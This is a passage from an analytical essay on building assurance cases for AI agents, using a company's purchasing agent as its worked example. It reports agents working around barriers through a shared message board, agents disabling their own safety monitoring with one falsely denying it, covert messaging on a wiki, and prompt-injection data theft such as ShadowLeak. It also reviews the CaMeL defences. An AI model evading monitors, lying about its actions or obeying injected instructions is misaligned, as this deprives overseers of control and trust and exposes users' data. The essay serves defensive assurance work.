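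By the causal definition, the failure counts as baseline unreliability, but an ordinary error rate would have been a poor guide to the danger. Agents shared what they found on an improvised message board, so one agent's success made others more likely to succeed. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. An error rate measured on solvable tasks would have missed most of the danger. An agent that keeps looking for a way around a barrier will also tend to find the barrier's weakest point, much as an attacker does.

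A threat model of outsiders would not have helped much either, because it describes someone who has to get text or commands into the system, and these agents were already inside with work to do. Wang and colleagues reproduced the start of such an episode with 70 agents, 35 of which could not finish their task. Of those 35, 11 posted requests for help when a configuration file listed a shared message board. None of the 70 posted when the file listed a read-only site instead.

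Other cases are harder to classify. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both had interpreted ordinary instructions as permission, and one then falsely denied what it had done. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the cause was overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade monitoring. The company can look for more misread instructions using ordinary tasks, but if the agents tend to evade monitoring, it also has to test them in situations where they would gain from doing so.

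Developers may not have a test for such behaviour before it occurs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

### Attacks that nobody notices

People usually notice a misdirected payment because the unpaid supplier complains, but nobody complains when an agent sends a price list to a stranger and then gives the user a normal answer. Most scenarios in the public injection competition required this kind of concealment, and participants still succeeded against every model.

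The company's other records may not help trace a failure to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. A crafted email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the company's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence of a public campaign that used it. But the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody was attacked, because victims might have had no trace to find.

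When attackers conceal their attacks, a company's records can understate the share of losses that attacks cause. Suppose an agent causes 100 losses by mistake and 50 through attacks, and the company notices 90% of the mistakes but only 20% of the attacks. Its records will contain 90 errors and 10 attacks, so attacks will appear to have caused 10% of the losses when they caused a third. In practice, nobody knows the true detection rates, so the company cannot correct its records by a standard factor.

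Misbehaviour that starts in the agent can go unreported too. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. The public learned of this through a report by independent researchers. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and communicated it in research publications. Even when a case is published, the public materials often contain very limited information, according to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent evaluator METR.

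The company can reduce the problem by checking payments that nobody has complained about. If it draws 3,000 at random from last year's 100,000 and finds none that went to a wrong account, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the share of wrong payments, whatever the cause. This bound holds even if fraudsters were active all year, because they cannot change past payments in response to a sample drawn afterwards. It does not apply to next year, when they may try something new. It also does not cover stolen data. To check for that, the company would have to sample the agent's outgoing messages and web requests, including those that run on the provider's servers.

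## How should an assurance case argue about each kind of failure?

The company may never find out whether an error or an attack caused a loss. But before the agent starts work, it can decide what to claim about each and what evidence each claim needs.

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 25,000 payments a quarter, averaging $2,000. A separate payment program blocks payments to any account that is not in the supplier file. It also holds any payment that would bring the day's total to one account above $10,000 until an employee approves it. Every week, employees compare the payments with suppliers' statements.

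The top claim is that unauthorised payments by the agent will cost the company no more than $125,000 between January and March 2027. A payment is unauthorised unless someone entitled to approve that amount for that account did so.

### Four claims under one

| Claim | What the company asserts for the quarter |
|---|---|
| Reliability | On invoices like last year's, in the same proportions, fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 goes to a wrong account (95% confidence) |
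| Manipulation | An outsider who controls one account in the supplier file, knows every published attack and can send any number of emails obtains no more than $50,000 |
| Interaction | No ordinary fault disables a limit that the manipulation claim relies on, and no defence pushes the error rate above 1 in 1,000 |
| Misbehaviour originating in the agent | The agent cannot change the supplier file, the payment limits or the logs, and does not try to get round them |

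The reliability claim is a rate, and it holds only for the stated mix of invoices. At 1 error in 1,000, the company should expect 25 wrong payments in the quarter. It budgets $74,000, enough for 37 average payments, because independent errors would exceed 37 less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in the selection of test invoices. Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is from how confident people can be in that assessment. Doubts about whether last year's invoices still resemble this year's belong to the second judgement.

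In the manipulation claim, the company specifies an attacker and the most that attacker can take. It can't use a rate of losses per payment, because it does not know how many frauds to expect. The attacker can take at most $10,000 a day for the five working days before the weekly check, or $50,000. Adding the $74,000 for errors gives $124,000.

Another kind of manipulation claim puts a limit on what an attacker can achieve with a given effort. An example is that an outsider who sends 50 emails has less than a 1% chance of getting the agent to reveal the company's price list. The company needs this kind of claim when it cannot cap the harm, as with a price list, which cannot be recalled once it is revealed.

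Either form requires deciding which attackers to include. Nuclear engineers choose a worst case that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the same method works for threats. Here the chosen threat is an outsider with one account. This excludes an employee who adds false accounts to the supplier file, so the company should write down that exclusion and plan how to recover from such a fraud.

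The company sets aside no money for misbehaviour that originates in the agent. One confirmed attempt to get round a control is enough reason to stop the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) calls such pass-or-fail conditions "floors", and a failed safety floor blocks approval even if the agent's average performance is high.

The four claims support the top claim only if they leave no gaps, and Bloomfield and Rushby would add a side-claim that they leave none. Most of this side-claim follows from the definitions of baseline unreliability and adversarially induced failure, which together cover every failure. Misbehaviour originating in the agent counts as baseline unreliability, but it has its own claim because ordinary invoices may never trigger it. Overlap between claims barely weakens the argument, but the case must explicitly exclude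 any failure that no claim covers, such as the dishonest employee's fraud.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A random sample of the company's invoices, run through the complete current system | Attack tests; a vendor's error rate on other companies' invoices |
| Manipulation | Inspection and testing of the payment program; attacks by testers with a stated budget | The error rate on honest invoices; a year without reported fraud |
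| Interaction | Honest invoices rerun with every defence active; deliberate faults in the account check | Separate results for the agent and for each defence |
| Misbehaviour originating in the agent | The permissions the agent really has; tasks it cannot complete within its authority | Resistance to outsiders' emails; success on solvable tasks |

The test with four versions of each task provides evidence for the first three rows, as long as the company keeps each version's results separate.

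*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a record that links each piece of evidence to a deployment, a test suite and a distribution of tasks, and does not let evidence from one deployment count for another. This rule is strict, since a buyer can surely learn something from a vendor's tests. But a buyer with different suppliers, permissions and payment limits has a different system from the one the vendor tested, even if both use the same model.

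Hsu and colleagues, who write about agents in banks, give the scope of a claim a standard form:

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*<sup>+</sup>, *A*<sup>−</sup>, *C*)

*T* is how far the agent acts without a person, *O* is the setting where it works, *A*<sup>+</sup> and *A*<sup>−</sup> are the actions it may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls around it. For the purchasing agent, *A*<sup>+</sup> would include paying an account in the supplier file, and *A*<sup>−</sup> would include editing the file. A tester can use each part to design a test that could prove the claim wrong. For example, if the written policy gives the agent read-only access to the supplier file, the tester can check whether the agent's login also allows changes.

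Pieces of evidence that look different can share a weakness. If the same language-model judge scores both the honest invoices and the attacks, and it misses transfers to subsidiaries, both results will look better than they should. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence or the different conditions under which each piece is valid.

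### "99.9% of tests passed, so attacks are rare"

Suppose a vendor bases its argument on an agent's 99.9% pass rate over 10,000 test runs. The test used 9,980 honest invoices and 20 fraudulent ones, and all 10 failures were on fraudulent invoices. The pass rate is correct, but half of the attacks succeeded.

The conclusion would not follow even if the agent had passed every test. The testers decided how many attacks to include, so the pass rate would be the same whether the company will receive 5 fraudulent emails next year or 50,000. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much evidence increases belief in a claim, and whether it also supports the opposite claim. The vendor's pass rate supports "attacks are rare" and "attacks are common" equally well, so it gives no reason to believe one over the other.

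A repaired argument first separates the results for honest invoices from the results for attacks. The agent made no errors on 9,980 honest invoices, so by the rule of three its error rate on invoices of that kind is at most about 3 in 10,000. This supports a reliability claim for any company whose invoices are similar. Ten of 20 attacks succeeded, so the success rate of such attacks is roughly between 27% and 73%, or in a wider range if several of them were variants of one idea. The company therefore cannot rely on the model to refuse, and has to base its claim about manipulation on the payment program.

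The repaired argument does not include an estimate of how often attacks occur, and the claim that one outsider can take at most $50,000 does not depend on one. The company could estimate this from its email records, but the estimate would leave out frauds that nobody noticed.

### Support from testing and support from design

Attack tests show that particular attacks failed, while a design can sometimes rule out a whole class of outcomes. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An argument that the core contains too little fissile material is much stronger than one that the core has enough but is very unlikely to melt into the wrong shape. They consider the confidence gained from attack testing "very low", and suggest having a separate, well-assured program check a component's output when checking it is easier than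 producing it. For example, comparing an account number with a file is much easier than understanding an invoice.

Training a model to resist injected instructions helps but offers no such guarantee. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several defences and concludes that they only partly reduce the risk. The studies of these defences used different agents, attacks and definitions of success.

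CaMeL, a 2025 design, bases its guarantee on the software around the model. A planning model receives only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values such as an amount or a date. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before it calls a tool.

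Suppose the purchasing manager asks for payment of a supplier's latest invoice, and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the price list to a stranger. The program has no step for sending the price list, and the instruction cannot add one because the planning model never reads the invoice. But the program does have a legitimate step for paying an account, and the invoice could contain a false account number. *CaMeLoT* warns that isolating the planning model may not stop an attacker from changing the data in a correctly chosen tool call. The company would need a policy requiring account numbers to come from the supplier file.

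Control-flow integrity protects the price list. It means that only trusted information determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. An attacker can still influence which planned branch the agent takes. For example, if the program pays overdue invoices today and schedules the rest, a fraudster can get paid today by changing the due date.

### When several agents work together

A company might give one agent access to its database, give another access to its email account, and have a third coordinate the two. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that the guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent uses CaMeL. They asked three agents running on GPT-5.2 to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but included the summary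 in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

They prove that this problem is general. An agent that reads untrusted data has either a sub-agent or a parent. If it has a sub-agent, some request will lead it to put the data into an instruction to that sub-agent. If it has a parent, some request will lead the parent to call the agent twice and base the second instruction on the first answer, which also turns untrusted text into an instruction. The proof assumes that agents will carry out such requests, as useful agents normally do.

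Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked runs per model and set-up. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

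The last figure is not strong evidence by itself, because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark and none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The better evidence is the rule that the interpreter enforces and the fact that every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents used the route this rule closes.

The design argument assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, that the agents form a tree in which each has only one parent, and that the interpreter tracks every dependency. The current interpreter can miss some. If a program sets a value according to something in an email, the interpreter may label that value as trusted. The planning model writes its programs in Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of the language prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. The tests also used no policies about data, so they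 do not show how well the system would protect an account number.

Security of this kind costs completed tasks. The table gives the share of harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (excluding refusals) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
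| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Stronger models lost less, which suggests the losses will shrink as models improve, but the pattern is uneven. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 8 percentage points with multi-CaMeL, while Fable 5 lost more than 20.

Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary purchasing agent that reads "second half of the order to follow" can decide to check the delivery note, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that check. On AssetOpsBench, some sub-agents that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones instead, and the parent agent's program carried on. A purchasing agent that did this might pay April's invoice instead of March's. The security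 measure has made this ordinary error more likely, so the company has to repeat its reliability test after adding the measure.

### What a payment cap guarantees

The company can argue that a payment cap works without a theory of how language models respond to text. It can have the payment program inspected and tested like any other software. It must also make sure that neither the agent nor anyone who controls the agent can change the cap.

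Approvals take employees' time. If 5% of the payments need approval, employees must review 1,250 a quarter, or about 20 every working day. Hsu and colleagues warn that people who supervise a competent system tend to start approving by reflex. They suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often employees change or reject a request, and planting harmless but incorrect requests to see how many of them employees catch. An employee who catches 90% of random mistakes may catch a far smaller share of a fraudster's requests, because the fraudster will make them look normal. The planted requests should therefore include convincing frauds as well as ordinary mistakes.

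The company can go further and remove the agent's power to pay. In an example by Hsu and colleagues, a bank's agent investigates payments that have gone wrong but may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank. A fraudster who hijacked that agent could still corrupt its internal notes and mislead an employee. With the same limit on payments, the purchasing agent would lose most of its benefit, since employees would have to make every payment themselves.

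A cap doesn't protect the price list, and CaMeL doesn't guard against a false account number unless it has a policy on account numbers. The company could therefore use both, with the cap supporting the claim about money and CaMeL supporting the claim about the price list.

### Defeaters and the events that reopen a claim

The company should record defeaters, the doubts it has to answer, for each of the four claims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping refuted defeaters in the case so later reviewers can see that somebody has already considered their doubts.

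| Claim | A defeater | The company's answer | Events that reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The test left out suppliers who send photographs of invoices | Sample their invoices and repeat the test | A different mix of invoices; a new model version |
| Manipulation | A fraudster may control two accounts in the file | Raise the top claim by $50,000, or cap the total across accounts | A new kind of attack; a change to the payment program |
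| Interaction | Employees may approve payments without reading them | Plant false requests and count how many they catch | Faster approvals; a new defence |
| Misbehaviour originating in the agent | The agent may behave better when it recognises a test | Monitor live work and record the doubt as unresolved | Wider permissions; an attempt to get round a control |

The reliability claim can become false even if the agent does not change. For example, a larger share of blurred invoices could push the error rate above 1 in 1,000. A newly published attack does not affect this claim, because honest suppliers will not send it.

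A new mix of invoices matters little for the manipulation claim, but a new attack can immediately invalidate a test result. How much the company then has to redo depends on the form of the claim. If the company relies on the model's resistance to support the claim that 50 emails have less than a 1% chance of extracting the price list, it has to run a new test at once. The $50,000 limit still holds unless the new attack also gets past the payment program. If the company responds with a new email filter, it also has to reassess the reliability claim.

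Hsu and colleagues attach such a list of events to every claim, in machine-readable form. The list distinguishes changes that cancel the claim from those that require only a partial retest. In their bank example, when the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends its approval of the agent until it has repeated the tests. Their sample claims also expire after a month even if nothing has changed. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends that an agent's assurance case also track which powers people have delegated to the agent and what is still unknown about it.

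A claim that depends on responding to new attacks must state how long the response takes. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer who needs a month to correct a deployment, and so has to show that risk will stay below the limit for at least the next month even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. Testers keep looking for new attacks after release, including on social media and black markets. For the purchasing company, the equivalent period is the five working days before the weekly check. If the check were monthly, the same fraudster could take about $210,000 in 21 working days.

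### Would one combined figure be enough?

The objection that victims care only about total risk applies to assurance cases as well as to benchmarks. Separate claims may even conceal a problem, because losses from errors and from fraud could each stay within their limits while the total is more than the company can afford. On this view, the company should calculate one expected loss and leave the causes to the engineers.

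The objection holds for the top claim, which is therefore a single amount in dollars. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise treat risk as a budget, in which even mundane failures, such as a faulty software update, leave less of the budget for other failures. But it does not follow that a combined figure can replace the claims beneath the top one.

One reason is that two causes can produce the same average number of losses a year but have very different worst years. Suppose errors cause an average of 10 independent losses a year. The chance of more than 20 in one year is about 0.2%. Suppose fraud also averages 10 losses a year, but once in ten years somebody finds a text that works on 100 invoices before anyone notices, and there are no losses from fraud in the other years. The chance of 100 losses in a year is then 10%. The company could not tell from the combined average of 20 losses a year that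 it should prepare for a year with 100 losses from fraud.

The fraud part of the figure can also change much faster. Clymer and colleagues show how to calculate it. Their case concerns people who try to get dangerous help from an AI assistant, but the method suits fraud as well. Testers measure how much an attacker achieves for the time spent, and experts estimate how much time attackers are willing to spend. If *S*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *n*(*t*) is the number of attackers who give up after that time, then:

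expected successes = Σ *n*(*t*) *S*(*t*)

Suppose 100 fraudsters try the purchasing agent in a year. Ninety give up after a day and have no chance of success, nine give up after a week and have a 1% chance each, and one gives up after a month and has a 20% chance. The company should expect 0.29 successful frauds. Then somebody publishes an attack that gives anyone a 5% chance on the first day. The expected number rises to at least 5.15, almost 18 times as many, although neither the agent nor the fraudsters' patience has changed. If the company had stored only its combined figure, it would not know which part to recalculate.

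Under the same method, the company can combine expected losses from attacks and from ordinary errors if both are in the same unit and it has an explicit estimate of attackers' numbers and persistence, with a range wide enough to reflect how little it knows. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts' judgement for part of this, and try to make each step err on the side of caution. If the decision is the same at both ends of the range, the company can act on the total. It should still record the two losses separately, so that it can update one without the other.

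Combining errors and attacks is also sound when a limit holds regardless of the cause. The company does not have to separate errors from fraud to know that no account can receive more than $10,000 a day without approval.

Combining confidence in different parts of a claim is harder than adding up amounts of money. Hsu and colleagues use three levels of evidence: the owner's own statement, tests by the owner and tests by an independent assessor. They rate each part of a claim separately and give the whole claim the lowest rating. Under this rule, an excellent test of the purchasing agent on honest invoices would not make up for an untested payment program.

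### Do published assurance cases separate the two?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to integrate them. They also argue that cases for the most advanced AI models rely too heavily on tests at release. They point out that aircraft engineers call a plane safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash during testing.

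Work on advanced AI has tended to start from the attacker. Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2024 that the safety commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul focused narrowly on malicious users, although an imperfect AI can do serious harm without a malicious user. The case by Clymer and colleagues covers only misuse and separately assumes that the assistant poses no other risk of the kind in question. The attacker in their case is the user, a novice with less than $30,000, while the purchasing agent's attacker is an outsider who sends it messages.

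A case can also be limited to misbehaviour that originates in the agent. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI agent might scheme against a fictional robot maker that wants it to write product code. Their doubts about timing would also apply to the purchasing agent, such as the delay between detecting a problem and responding, and the chance that the agent becomes more capable while the claim is in force. They found that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which developers do not make available. They also found that someone might attack the assurance tools. For the purchasing company, that could mean altering the logs it uses to check the agent.

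Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues treat attacks and ordinary errors as one class, since they count any input that leads to unintended output as an attack. One defeater in their case for a model that translates computer code is that an attacker might switch context in a way the filters do not cover. They expect some attacks to succeed, and judge a case by how well the developer handles them. But because their definition is so broad, a defeater about a clever attacker and one about a confused user count against the same claim of robustness.

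*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) uses "adversarial" in yet another sense, to mean the worst change that a search can find within a fixed budget, whether or not a malicious person would make it. The framework tests these changes separately from ordinary faults, such as a service that times out. However, a run counts as a failure if it breaks any of the rules for a complete run, so an assessor would need the record of what the testers changed to sort the failures by cause. Paduraru and colleagues have not yet reported results.

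*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a reusable template and sorts claims into those based on assertions, constraints and capabilities. None of these categories depends on whether somebody caused a failure deliberately, so a company could use the template whether or not it separates attacks from ordinary errors.

The profile by Hsu and colleagues comes closest to what the purchasing company needs. It makes a bounded claim, lists forbidden actions and the events that cancel the claim, and keeps different measures separate instead of averaging them. Its test scenarios include instructions hidden in outside material alongside missing data and unclear requests. But the profile does not cover whether an agent's cybersecurity is adequate, and it does not require separate results for attacks and ordinary errors. A company that received such a profile from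 a vendor would have to ask for those separate results, and ask how skilled the people who wrote the attacks were and what budget they had.
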